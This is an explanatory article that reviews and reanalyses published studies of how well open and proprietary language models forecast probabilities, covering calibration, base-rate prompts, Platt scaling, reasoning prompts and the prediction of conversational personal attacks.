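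Most of the gap between 0.661 and 0.250 therefore comes from the level of the forecasts. The scaled scores of 0.229 and 0.220 are a fairer comparison, and the written percentages do slightly better on them. This is even though the researchers drew each written answer at random from the model's distribution, which adds noise, whereas a token probability is the same every time.

A much larger test of Llama 3 also found that it ranked cases well but gave poor probabilities. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gave 17 models ten facts about each person in a test set of 160,000, drawn from a 2018 US census survey, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The answer is uncertain, as it is for a question about the future, because people with the same ten characteristics have different incomes.

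In the multiple-choice format, the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word and averaged over both orders of the options. In the numeric format, they asked for a probability, started the answer with "0." and took the two digits to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| | Multiple choice: Brier | ECE | AUC | Written number: Brier | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
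| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so forecasting 37% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.23. The instruction-tuned 70B Llama model scored worse than that with multiple-choice prompts. It ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people (AUC of 0.86 versus 0.79), but the regression's probabilities were much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.18.

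Instruction tuning raised the AUC of the 8B model and left that of the 70B model unchanged, but it made both worse calibrated in the multiple-choice format. The base models gave most people a probability near 50%, while the instruction-tuned ones often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The instruction-tuned 70B model's confidence in its answers was on average 22 percentage points above its accuracy, while the base version's was 7 points below. Brier scores alone would therefore be misleading about the 70B model, because instruction tuning made its score worse without changing how well it ranked people.

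Asking the instruction-tuned models for a number improved both Brier scores to 0.23, which only matches the constant forecast. AUC fell by 0.04 for the 8B model and 0.02 for the 70B model, so the whole gain came from better calibration. Cruz and colleagues saw the same trade-off in most of the instruction-tuned models they tested, sometimes with a large gain in calibration for a small loss in AUC. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and AUC fell by only 0.02.

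Overconfidence of this kind makes high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions built from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. The model's median AUC was 0.71 and its median calibration error was 0.17. On many datasets, its forecasts were instead too low throughout or too high throughout. When the researchers plotted how often the event happened against the forecast, the whole curve for these datasets lay above or below the diagonal line that well-calibrated forecasts would follow.

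This is a level shift, and the model can still rank cases well. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can identify the characteristics that matter while failing to match how common the outcome is. A general instruction to be cautious or avoid extreme answers would not fix this, because the right correction depends on the task's base rate, which such an instruction does not supply.

### Putting the base rate in the prompt

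Sicilia and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating the base rate, for example that this type of conversation ends with a personal attack "about 50% of the time". In one version the figure came from the data. In another it was deliberately too high or too low, to imitate a poor human guess. The wrong figures lay outside the 95% confidence interval that a sample of 50 conversations would give. For a true base rate of 50%, they would be below about 36% or above about 64%.

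The Brier scores for stated forecasts were:

| Base rate in the prompt | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B, scaled | GPT-4 | GPT-4, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.211 |
| Wrong | 0.236 | | 0.227 | |
| True | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.207 |

For Llama, stating the true base rate in the prompt improves the score by 0.030, and so does Platt scaling without a stated base rate. Using both leaves the score at 0.221, no better than either method alone, which suggests that they correct the same fault. If they corrected different faults, the combined score should be about 0.190.

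Platt scaling can correct only the level and spread of the forecasts. If the extra sentence had also helped Llama recognise which conversations would end badly, the forecasts made with it would still be better after both sets were scaled. But the scaled forecasts score 0.221 with the sentence and 0.220 without it. This is expected because the sentence gives the same number for every conversation in a collection, so it cannot help distinguish one from another.

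GPT-4's gains from the base rate and from scaling overlap less completely. The base rate alone improves its score by 0.020, scaling alone by 0.027, and the two together by 0.031. Some of the extra 0.004 over scaling alone could be better discrimination, but a difference that small could also be chance.

Stating even a wrong base rate in the prompt improved both models' forecasts. The Llama models' own estimates of how often these conversations end in a deal, a donation or an attack were evidently even less accurate. A forum with no records of its own could therefore benefit from including a rough estimate, although a forecast that scores 0.236 is still worse than the constant forecast.

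Llama's published skill scores, 5.0% with the wrong base rate and 2.7% with the true one, seem to contradict this only because Sicilia and colleagues changed the reference forecast along with the prompt. When the prompt gave the wrong base rate, they compared Llama with a forecaster who always gives that wrong figure, whose Brier score works out at about 0.248. Against a forecaster who always gives the true base rate, whose Brier score is 0.226, Llama's skill score with the wrong base rate is −4%.

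Llama's small average bias can also hide larger errors. Its stated forecasts were only 1.3 percentage points too low overall, but that average covers eight collections with different outcomes, so forecasts that are too high for one can cancel forecasts that are too low for another. The Brier score squares each error before averaging, so the errors do not cancel. When the researchers looked only at unpleasant outcomes, such as personal attacks and refusals to donate, Llama's forecasts were 5.6 points too low and GPT-4's were 11 points too low.

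A prompt can also include a number that differs from question to question. On the forecasting benchmark that Karger and colleagues built, some prompts included the crowd's current forecast for each market question. With this forecast, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, improved from 0.133 to 0.107 on 76 market forecasts. On questions generated from data series, some prompts gave only the current value, such as a chess player's rating, and the model scored 0.138 with or without it. The crowd's forecasts can improve a model's ranking of the questions because they contain judgements about each one. Because those judgements are the crowd's, a fair test of the model would compare its forecasts with the crowd's own.

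### Advice from human forecasting

Good forecasters start from the frequency of similar events, break a question into parts and look for arguments on both sides. These habits are easy to put into a prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on Llama 3.1 405B and three proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. The control prompt was a simple request for a probability between 0% and 100%, and each of the other 37 added one idea.

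The 100 questions came from the benchmark of Karger and colleagues and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Averaged over all the prompts, Llama had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly worse than the other three models' scores of 0.208 to 0.215. The effect of each prompt is an average over all four models.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Standard deviation | Change in Brier score, simple test | Change in Brier score, mixed model |
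|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 18.5 | | |
| Think in frequencies | 42.7% | 20.2 | −0.019 (p = 0.02) | −0.014 (p = 0.77) |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 20.7 | −0.016 (p = 0.04) | −0.011 (p = 0.77) |
| Chain of thought | 43.5% | 22.1 | −0.016 (p = 0.09) | −0.011 (p = 0.77) |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 25.0 | +0.025 (p = 0.04) | +0.030 (p < 0.001) |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 47.0% | 22.4 | +0.028 (p = 0.01) | +0.033 (p < 0.001) |

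The base-rate prompt instructed the model to give the historical frequency of similar events and adjust from there. The model had to find this figure itself, whereas the prompts in the conversation experiments supplied it. The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability and update it. The last prompt in the table instructed it to give several answers and choose between them.

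When 37 prompts are tested at the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear to matter even if none did. The p-values in the table include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among significant results. After this correction, three prompts beat the control in the simple test: thinking in frequencies, base rate first, and "step-back", which asks for a general principle before the forecast.

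None of them passed the stricter test. The simple test treats the roughly 390 comparisons for a prompt as independent, but they come from only 100 questions, each answered by four models. If a prompt suits one question, it may help all four models on it. The stricter test, a mixed model, allows for this by giving each question and each model its own typical difference from the control. Only the two harmful prompts had a significant effect in this test, which was the researchers' main analysis.

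Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the base-rate prompt with chain of thought gave no improvement at all in the mixed model. One prompt did harm. It came from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and took the model through several steps:

1. Rephrase the question as a statement about the future.
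2. Give the odds that the statement will turn out true, as if making a bet.
3. Think of two or three other statements that would make it more or less likely.
4. Give new odds on the assumption that each of those is true.
5. Combine everything into a final forecast.

The odds prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 in the mixed model, with a corrected p-value of 0.01. In the simple test, it worsened the score by 0.016, which was no longer significant after correction. The evidence that the odds prompt hurts therefore depends on the choice of test, as does the evidence that the base-rate prompt helps.

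Much of the difference between prompts may come from how high their average forecasts were. In the first study, prompts that raised the average forecast tended to do worse than those that lowered it. In the published averages, the correlation between a prompt's average forecast and its change in Brier score is 0.66, and it is almost the same without the two clearly harmful prompts. The odds prompt had an average forecast of 50%, higher than the average for any of the six models in the second study. If 35% of the questions resolved "yes", raising an average forecast from 45% to 50% would worsen the Brier score by 0.0125, at least half of the loss the researchers measured.

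Yates's decomposition splits the Brier score into four terms, one of which is the variance of the forecasts, which raises the score. The Bayesian prompt increased the forecasts' standard deviation from 18.5 to 25.0 points, so this term rose by 0.25² − 0.185² = 0.028, slightly more than the loss of 0.025 in the simple test. The forecasts became more spread out, with little extra information to justify the wider spread.

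The base-rate prompt is more promising. It lowered the average forecast by 2.5 points, which would improve the score by 0.0045 at a base rate of 35%, and by at most 0.022, if none of the events happened. The forecasts also became more spread out, which worsens the score by 0.009. These two effects cannot produce all of the 0.016 improvement in the simple test at any base rate, so the covariance between forecasts and outcomes must also have risen.

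That could mean better discrimination, but covariance also rises when a model moves its forecasts further from the average without changing their order. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 0.027 even if all the comparisons were independent. AUC for each prompt, or Brier scores after Platt scaling, would show how much of the improvement came from better ranking.

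An older experiment shows how easily the overall level of the forecasts can confuse such comparisons. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google model that is not open-weight and is now several generations old, on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. They scored its forecasts for 78 events that were still open on 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended, and compared them with the market's prices on that day.

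| | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that did not | Equal weight to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Breaking the event into parts | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| Averaging several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |

The basic prompt beat the market and every forecasting strategy. Pratt and colleagues suspected that this was because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities and most of the events did not happen. Its forecasts rose when they asked it to write a rationale first. They thought the strategies also raised its forecasts, which worsened its scores without making it a worse forecaster.

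They also rewrote each event as its opposite, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but PaLM 2 gave the original events an average of 25% and the reversed ones 60%, a total of about 86%. This check is useful for any model because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A total well below 100% means that the model tends to answer too low regardless of which event it is asked about.

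A general rise in the forecasts explains the results of some strategies better than others. Breaking events into parts reduced the error on events that happened and more than tripled it on those that did not, as a general rise would. With the base-rate strategy, the error on events that did not happen barely changed, but the error on those that did rose from 0.341 to 0.455. Raising all the forecasts cannot have caused that increase, and the model appears to have become worse at identifying the events that would occur.

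Low forecasts alone can't explain the basic prompt's score either. The figures for the two groups imply that about 26% of the events happened, so the best constant forecast, 26% for every event, would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2's score of 0.122 is much better, so it did distinguish to some extent between events that happened and events that didn't.

The researchers gave events that happened the same total weight as those that did not, to remove the advantage of low forecasts. On this measure the market scored best, and averaging several personas overtook the basic prompt. But the new weights treat the events as if half of them had happened, so they reward forecasts that average about 50%, just as the ordinary score rewarded forecasts that averaged about 26%. AUC would have compared the prompts without favouring either level.

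### Reasoning before the forecast

Written reasoning could improve a forecast by bringing relevant facts together, or it could just change how high or how extreme the forecast is. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, forecasts made with the chain-of-thought prompt were slightly lower on average than those made with the control prompt and considerably more spread out. Their improvement was not significant in either test after correction.

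Models trained to reason at length did not stand out in that study either. In the second round, o1 scored 0.216 and o1-mini 0.217, compared with 0.218 for Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is rough because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, two months later than theirs, and the study was not designed to rank the models.

Karger and colleagues tested reasoning prompts on 17 models, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Their "zero-shot" prompt asked only for a forecast, while their "scratchpad" prompt gave the model a procedure to follow first, including rephrasing the question to check its meaning. On the full set of 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.143 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.123 with the scratchpad prompt, with the crowd's forecasts available in both cases. Neither Llama model reached the top ten. Qwen1.5 110B was the only open-weight model that did, scoring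 0.142 with the scratchpad prompt and the crowd's forecasts.

One reason for caution about these results is that an earlier research team developed the scratchpad partly by changing its wording and watching the Brier score. That process keeps wording that improves the score, whether it improves the reasoning or only shifts the forecasts to a better overall level. A gain from such a shift may disappear on questions with a different base rate.

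More recent figures are available for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, used direct and chain-of-thought prompts as baselines for their own forecasting method:

| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct: Brier | ECE | Chain of thought: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Futures | 0.212 | 0.093 | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| Metaculus | 0.267 | 0.209 | 0.189 | 0.125 |
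| Polymarket | 0.207 | 0.154 | 0.206 | 0.147 |
| Future-as-Label | 0.292 | 0.197 | 0.270 | 0.157 |
| Average | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.136 |

About four-fifths of the average improvement comes from the Metaculus questions. Reasoning made almost no difference on Polymarket, and both the Brier score and calibration were slightly worse with it on AI-Futures. It helped on Future-as-Label, but its Brier score of 0.270 there is still worse than answering 50% to every question.

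Some evidence suggests that the average gain from chain of thought goes beyond calibration. Liu and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, which moves all forecasts towards or away from 50%, to the direct forecasts. This reduced the average calibration error of those forecasts to 0.137, almost the same as with chain of thought, but improved their Brier score only to 0.233, still 0.012 worse than with chain of thought. Temperature scaling cannot correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall, so part of that gap could come from chain of thought producing forecasts with a better average.

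The benefit of chain of thought also varied with the model and the questions. On four other question sets, it improved GPT-4o mini's average Brier score from 0.265 to 0.259 but worsened Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.242 to 0.256. Gemini's calibration error also rose, from 0.143 to 0.165. The same prompt had improved both of Gemini's scores on the first four sets. A reasoning prompt chosen on one group of questions can therefore worsen the same model's forecasts on another.

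## What uncertainty-aware prompting did to Llama 3.1 and other open models

Sicilia and Alikhani tested whether their uncertainty-aware prompt, which asks for a likelihood from 1 to 10, makes forecasts of personal attacks more accurate and less biased than their yes/no prompt does. They used five instruction-tuned open-weight models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B.

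The researchers gave each model 200 unfinished discussions from Wikipedia talk pages and 200 from ChangeMyView on Reddit. The prompt described the model as an expert in predicting people's beliefs and actions, and asked whether the conversation would end in a personal attack. The researchers counted a likelihood of 6 or more as a predicted attack.

| Average of both sets | Accuracy: yes/no | Accuracy: 1 to 10 | F1: yes/no | F1: 1 to 10 | Bias: yes/no | Bias: 1 to 10 |
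|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.75% | 62.75% | 0.697 | 0.699 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.25% | 61.75% | 0.684 | 0.656 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.75% | 52.75% | 0.323 | 0.378 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.5% | 58.75% | 0.380 | 0.505 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.5% | 51.5% | 0.221 | 0.344 | −0.49 | −0.41 |

Bias is the share of discussions in which the model predicted an attack minus the share in which one happened. With the yes/no prompt, Qwen2 predicted attacks far too rarely, with a bias of −0.49. The uncertainty-aware prompt helped the three models that had done badly, but it made no difference to the smaller Llama and made the larger one less accurate. Llama 70B's average bias was only −0.01 because its biases of −0.12 on Wikipedia and +0.10 on Reddit nearly cancelled out.

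Sicilia and Alikhani did not report a Brier score, a calibration error or an AUC. A yes/no answer contains no probability to score, and they converted the 1-to-10 answers to yes or no before scoring them. Their experiment therefore measured only changes in yes/no predictions and cannot show that asking for a likelihood improves calibration. Those changes could come either from better discrimination or from a model answering "yes" more often.

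### Rebuilding the counts

The published figures are enough to work out how many attacks each model caught and how many false alarms it raised. Let e be the error rate (1 − accuracy), s the statistical bias and F the F1 score. The error rate is false alarms plus missed attacks, and the bias is false alarms minus missed attacks. As shares of all discussions:

false alarms = (e + s)/2

missed attacks = (e − s)/2

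F1 equals 2 × caught / (2 × caught + e), which rearranges to:

attacks caught = F × e / (2(1 − F))

With the yes/no prompt on Reddit, Mixtral had an accuracy of 54%, a bias of −0.32 and an F1 of 0.494. These figures imply that it raised false alarms in 7% of discussions, missed attacks in 39% and caught them in 22%. The base rate is the sum of caught and missed attacks, or 61%.

Sicilia and Alikhani state that each set contains 100 discussions with an attack and 100 without, a base rate of 50%. The same calculation for every model and prompt gives base rates of 52% to 54% on Wikipedia and 60% to 62% on Reddit. These are reconstructed from rounded figures, but rounding changes them by less than half a percentage point. Qwen2's published bias on Reddit with the yes/no prompt, −0.53, is also impossible at a base rate of 50%, where the lowest possible bias is −0.50, for a model that never predicts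 an attack.

The difference changes the baseline the models have to beat. Answering "yes" every time would be right in about 61% of the Reddit discussions and 54% of the Wikipedia ones, an average of about 57%. The five models averaged 56.35% accuracy with the yes/no prompt and 57.5% with the uncertainty-aware one. On Reddit, only Llama 70B did better than a constant "yes", and with the uncertainty-aware prompt its margin was less than one point.

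A constant "yes" looks even better on F1. Its F1 is 2b/(1 + b) at a base rate of b, or about 0.76 on Reddit and 0.70 on Wikipedia. None of the models exceeded 0.75 on Reddit with either prompt, and the best Wikipedia result was 0.698.

### Better separation or a lower threshold

The next table divides the reconstructed counts by the number of discussions of each kind. Each cell shows the share of attacks the model correctly predicted, followed by the share of civil discussions in which it wrongly predicted an attack.

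| Caught / false alarms | Wikipedia: yes/no | Wikipedia: 1 to 10 | Reddit: yes/no | Reddit: 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% / 32% | 70% / 35% | 82% / 79% | 81% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% / 26% | 53% / 28% | 81% / 56% | 78% / 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% / 1% | 15% / 1% | 33% / 18% | 39% / 28% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16% / 3% | 26% / 5% | 37% / 18% | 51% / 27% |
| Qwen2 72B | 14% / 1% | 19% / 4% | 11% / 5% | 26% / 15% |

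Mixtral had the largest gain in accuracy. With the uncertainty-aware prompt, it caught many more attacks on Reddit but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for "yes" would have both effects, even if the model got no better at telling discussions that lead to attacks from those that don't.

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the gain came from the threshold. Suppose Mixtral gives each discussion a hidden risk score, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for discussions that end in an attack and those that stay civil. A false-alarm rate of 18% puts the threshold 0.91 standard deviations above the average for civil discussions, and a hit rate of 37% puts it 0.34 standard deviations above the average for those that end in an attack. The two averages are therefore 0.57 standard deviations apart.

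With the uncertainty-aware prompt, the same steps give a distance of 0.64, only slightly larger than the earlier 0.57. If only the threshold had fallen, Mixtral would have caught about 48% of attacks at its new false-alarm rate, rather than the 51% it did catch. The lower threshold could therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the rise in caught attacks. The Wikipedia results contain too few false alarms for a similar estimate, with three under one prompt and five under the other.

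Llama 70B shows the opposite pattern. It predicted attacks about equally often with both prompts, in 42% of the Wikipedia discussions and just over 70% of the Reddit ones, so its threshold barely moved. Its predictions got slightly worse, with 14 more mistakes in 400 discussions. Llama 8B hardly changed. On Reddit it predicted an attack in four out of five discussions whether or not one was coming, which gave it a respectable F1 of 0.70 but lower accuracy than always predicting an attack.

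Bias can also shrink partly because a model makes new mistakes. Mistral's bias on Reddit improved from −0.34 to −0.27, but its accuracy fell by half a point. It missed six or seven fewer attacks and raised seven or eight more false alarms. Both changes brought the bias closer to zero, though only the drop in missed attacks helps a moderator.

### How large a difference 400 discussions can show

Sicilia and Alikhani marked one gain in accuracy as statistically significant, Mixtral's 5.25 points. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error without assuming anything about how the results are distributed. For a single accuracy measured on 400 discussions, the two-sided 95% margin is:

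√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 400)) = 0.068

That is a margin of 6.8 percentage points either way, already wider than the gain. The margin doubles to 13.6 points for a difference between two prompts on the same discussion, because that difference can be −1, 0 or +1. The researchers also marked the reductions in bias for Mixtral (nine points) and Qwen2 (eight points) as significant, but both fall within the same 13.6-point margin.

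Hoeffding's inequality gives very conservative bounds, so the gain may still be real. McNemar's test would suit this design better, because it uses only the discussions that a model got right with one prompt and wrong with the other. Mixtral got 21 more right with the uncertainty-aware prompt. That would be significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than about 115 of the 400 discussions changed between right and wrong, but Sicilia and Alikhani did not publish how many changed. Some answers would change even if the researchers ran the same prompt twice, because they sampled each answer at random.

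### Platt scaling with 50 discussions

An answer from 1 to 10 has a practical advantage over a yes or no because a forum can adjust it. Sicilia and Alikhani divided each answer by ten to get a probability, fitted Platt scaling on 50 discussions from each set and scored the other 150. Because there are only ten possible answers, scaling with a positive τ just moves the threshold from between 5 and 6 to another point on the same scale.

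The average F1 rose from 0.538 to 0.673, and Qwen2's nearly doubled, from 0.349 to 0.673. Sicilia and Alikhani conclude that scaling gives "the least biased and most accurate forecasts". But always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.667 at the stated base rate of 50%, and about 0.73 on average at the reconstructed base rates.

They published no accuracy for the scaled answers, but it follows from F1 and bias if the base rate b is known:

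accuracy = 1 − (1 − F)(2b + s)

This holds because a model answers "yes" in a share b + s of the discussions. F1 is twice the caught attacks divided by (b + s) + b, and the errors equal that denominator minus twice the caught attacks.

Mixtral's scaled results on Reddit show the base rate among the 150 discussions. Its F1 of 0.779 and bias of +0.36 are compatible only if it predicted "yes" for at least 97% of the discussions and about 64% of all 150 ended in an attack. Scaling had made Mixtral predict "yes" for all or nearly all the Reddit discussions, which also gave it the highest F1 of any model in the table.

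At that base rate, the other Reddit results look like this:

| Reddit, before and after scaling | F1 | Bias | Reconstructed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 → 0.709 | +0.15 → +0.10 | 59% → 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.730 → 0.730 | +0.05 → +0.05 | 64% → 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.554 → 0.567 | −0.29 → +0.01 | 56% → 44% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.620 → 0.779 | −0.22 → +0.36 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.365 → 0.615 | −0.44 → −0.15 | 47% → 56% |
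| Constant "yes" | 0.78 | +0.36 | 64% |

Mistral's bias almost disappeared, but its accuracy dropped by 12 points. Its new F1 and bias are exactly what reversing all its original answers would produce. The likely cause is a negative τ, which reverses the order of the forecasts. With only 50 discussions and a model that barely separates them, the fitted τ can be negative by chance. A forum that uses this method should check the sign of τ before relying on the result.

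Scaling worked better on Wikipedia. If the base rate among the 150 Wikipedia discussions was also 54%, average accuracy rose from about 60% to 65%, well above the 54% from always answering "yes". Mixtral detected 58% of attacks instead of 31%, while its false alarms rose from 5% to 17%. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, the distance between its two groups was about 1.2 standard deviations both before and after scaling, so the model had already been separating the discussions reasonably well, but with the threshold in the wrong place.

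The average bias across the two sets hides how biased each model was on each set, because positive and negative values partly cancel. After scaling, Mixtral's average was +0.11, but its bias was −0.15 on Wikipedia and +0.36 on Reddit. Qwen2's +0.04 was the average of +0.23 and −0.15.

### Later tests of likelihood answers

*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, on conversations from GitHub, where programmers discuss software. Of these threads, 159 turned toxic and 207 did not. Each model first summarised how the participants were treating each other, leaving out the technical content. It then read only its summary and gave a probability that the conversation would turn toxic.

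The researchers compared two prompts for writing the summary. One gave the model examples of good summaries. The other took it through a series of steps, such as noting each person's intentions, following changes in tone and finding what had caused tension. They published F1 scores at four thresholds:

| Model and summary prompt | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, examples | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.708 | 0.525 |
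| Llama 3.3 70B, steps | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, examples | 0.612 | 0.747 | 0.410 | 0.281 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, steps | 0.614 | 0.901 | 0.644 | 0.491 |

With the best threshold for each prompt, Llama scores almost the same with and without the step-by-step summaries (0.850 and 0.852). The summaries seem to improve its forecasts considerably at a threshold of 50%, but their main effect may have been to raise the probabilities it stated. Qwen's best scores differ by much more, 0.747 and 0.901, although testing a threshold between 10% and 30% might have reduced the gap.

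Qwen's forecasts with the step-by-step summaries were also far too low for a 50% threshold. At that threshold, the model caught 76 of the 159 toxic threads with one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 30% for the same forecasts caught 137 with eight false alarms and raised accuracy from 77% to 92%.

Those results look somewhat better than they should, because Imran and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same threads they used for the final scores and had removed 34 threads that turned toxic without warning. On 308 threads from another collection, the best F1 scores were 0.797 for Qwen and 0.776 for Llama. The study also had no yes/no prompt, so it does not repeat Sicilia and Alikhani's comparison, but it confirms how much the choice of threshold can change a prompt's apparent value.

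One way around this is to use a score that covers every threshold. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) reports one such score, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Unlike AUC, this area depends on the base rate. A random ranking scores about 0.50 on the balanced Wikipedia set but about 0.22 on the paper's GitHub set, where 202 of 898 conversations turned toxic.

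Another option is to compare two systems at the same false-alarm rate, as *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) does for a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The model gives a new probability of an attack after every comment on Reddit. When the probability crosses the threshold, the paper's system generates ten possible next replies. If at least eight bring the probability back down, it waits instead of raising an alarm.

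Waiting cut the false-alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy at 70.9%. A higher threshold would also have reduced false alarms, so the researchers raised the ordinary model's threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 26.7%. The ordinary model then caught 66.8% of attacks, while the system that waits caught 68.4%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points that moving the threshold could not provide. A similar comparison of Mixtral's two prompts would have needed a probability from each.

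### Are the Llama models close to the limit?

Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that asking for a likelihood did not help Llama 3.1 because the models were already extracting most of what can be learned from the transcripts. As evidence, they cite a specialised model trained on these collections, which averaged about 64% accuracy in a similar and slightly easier test.

Later results make this plausible for Wikipedia, where Llama 8B reached 67.5% with the yes/no prompt and Tran and colleagues reached 68.5% after fine-tuning the same model. The prompted model may have had the harder task, because Sicilia and Alikhani cut the discussions at random points. Accuracy depends heavily on how early the transcript stops. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained Mistral 7B to predict attacks on Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 56.0%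 from the first two comments, 61.9% from the first four and 64.5% from all but the last.

On Reddit, Llama 8B gained nothing from being asked for a likelihood even though it had plenty of room to improve, so saturation does not explain the results there. With the yes/no prompt it scored 58%, lower than always answering "yes" would have scored, whereas its fine-tuned version scored 70.0% on a balanced Reddit set.

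Kim and colleagues also tested nine volunteers, who read Reddit discussions one comment at a time and raised an alarm when they expected an attack. In their second round, the volunteers caught 55.6% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, which is an accuracy of about 70% on a balanced set. The best fine-tuned models are about as accurate, so 70% may be close to the limit for this kind of test. But the estimate comes from only 84 discussions, and the volunteers had improved from 62% in the previous round, so people with more practice might do better.

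### Does preference training make models reluctant to predict harm?

Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that preference training, which teaches models to avoid harm, also makes them less likely to predict it. The strong negative bias of Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen2 fits this explanation. The two Llama models fit it less well, since they are also preference-trained but both predicted too many attacks on Reddit.

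A general tendency to answer "no" would be a simpler explanation for the negative bias. Both question sets ask only about attacks, so "yes" always means harm, and a model that tends to say "no" to any question would look the same as one that is reluctant to predict harm.

The earlier experiments by Sicilia and colleagues can partly separate the two. Their unpleasant outcomes included personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate. For the last two, the prompt asked about the pleasant outcome, such as whether both people would be satisfied, and the researchers then reversed the forecasts. A model that always answers "no" would therefore predict too few attacks but too many unhappy negotiators and refusals, and these errors would tend to cancel out.

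| Average forecast minus average outcome, in percentage points | All outcomes | Unpleasant outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1.1 | −11 |
| Llama 2 70B, stated forecasts | −1.3 | −5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, token-probability forecasts | −49.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, stated forecasts | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, stated forecasts | +1.8 | −10.6 |
| 1-billion-parameter model trained like Zephyr | +6.5 | +3.5 |

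The token-probability forecasts of Llama 2 70B resemble those of a model that always answers "no", with a very large negative bias overall and almost none on unpleasant outcomes. GPT-4 and Zephyr show the reverse, which is better evidence of a specific tendency to underpredict harm. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that Zephyr may have acquired the bias from larger models, because it was trained on their outputs. But the smallest model, trained in the same style, predicted too many unpleasant outcomes, and Llama 2 7B had almost no bias on them.

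GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, also erred in the opposite direction, labelling almost three-quarters of the balanced Wikipedia discussions as heading for an attack. It caught 88.8% of the real attacks, but only 60.3% of its warnings were correct. The same researchers found that language models rarely write offensive replies without further training, which they attribute to the models' safety mechanisms, but this pattern evidently did not carry over to GPT-4o's predictions.

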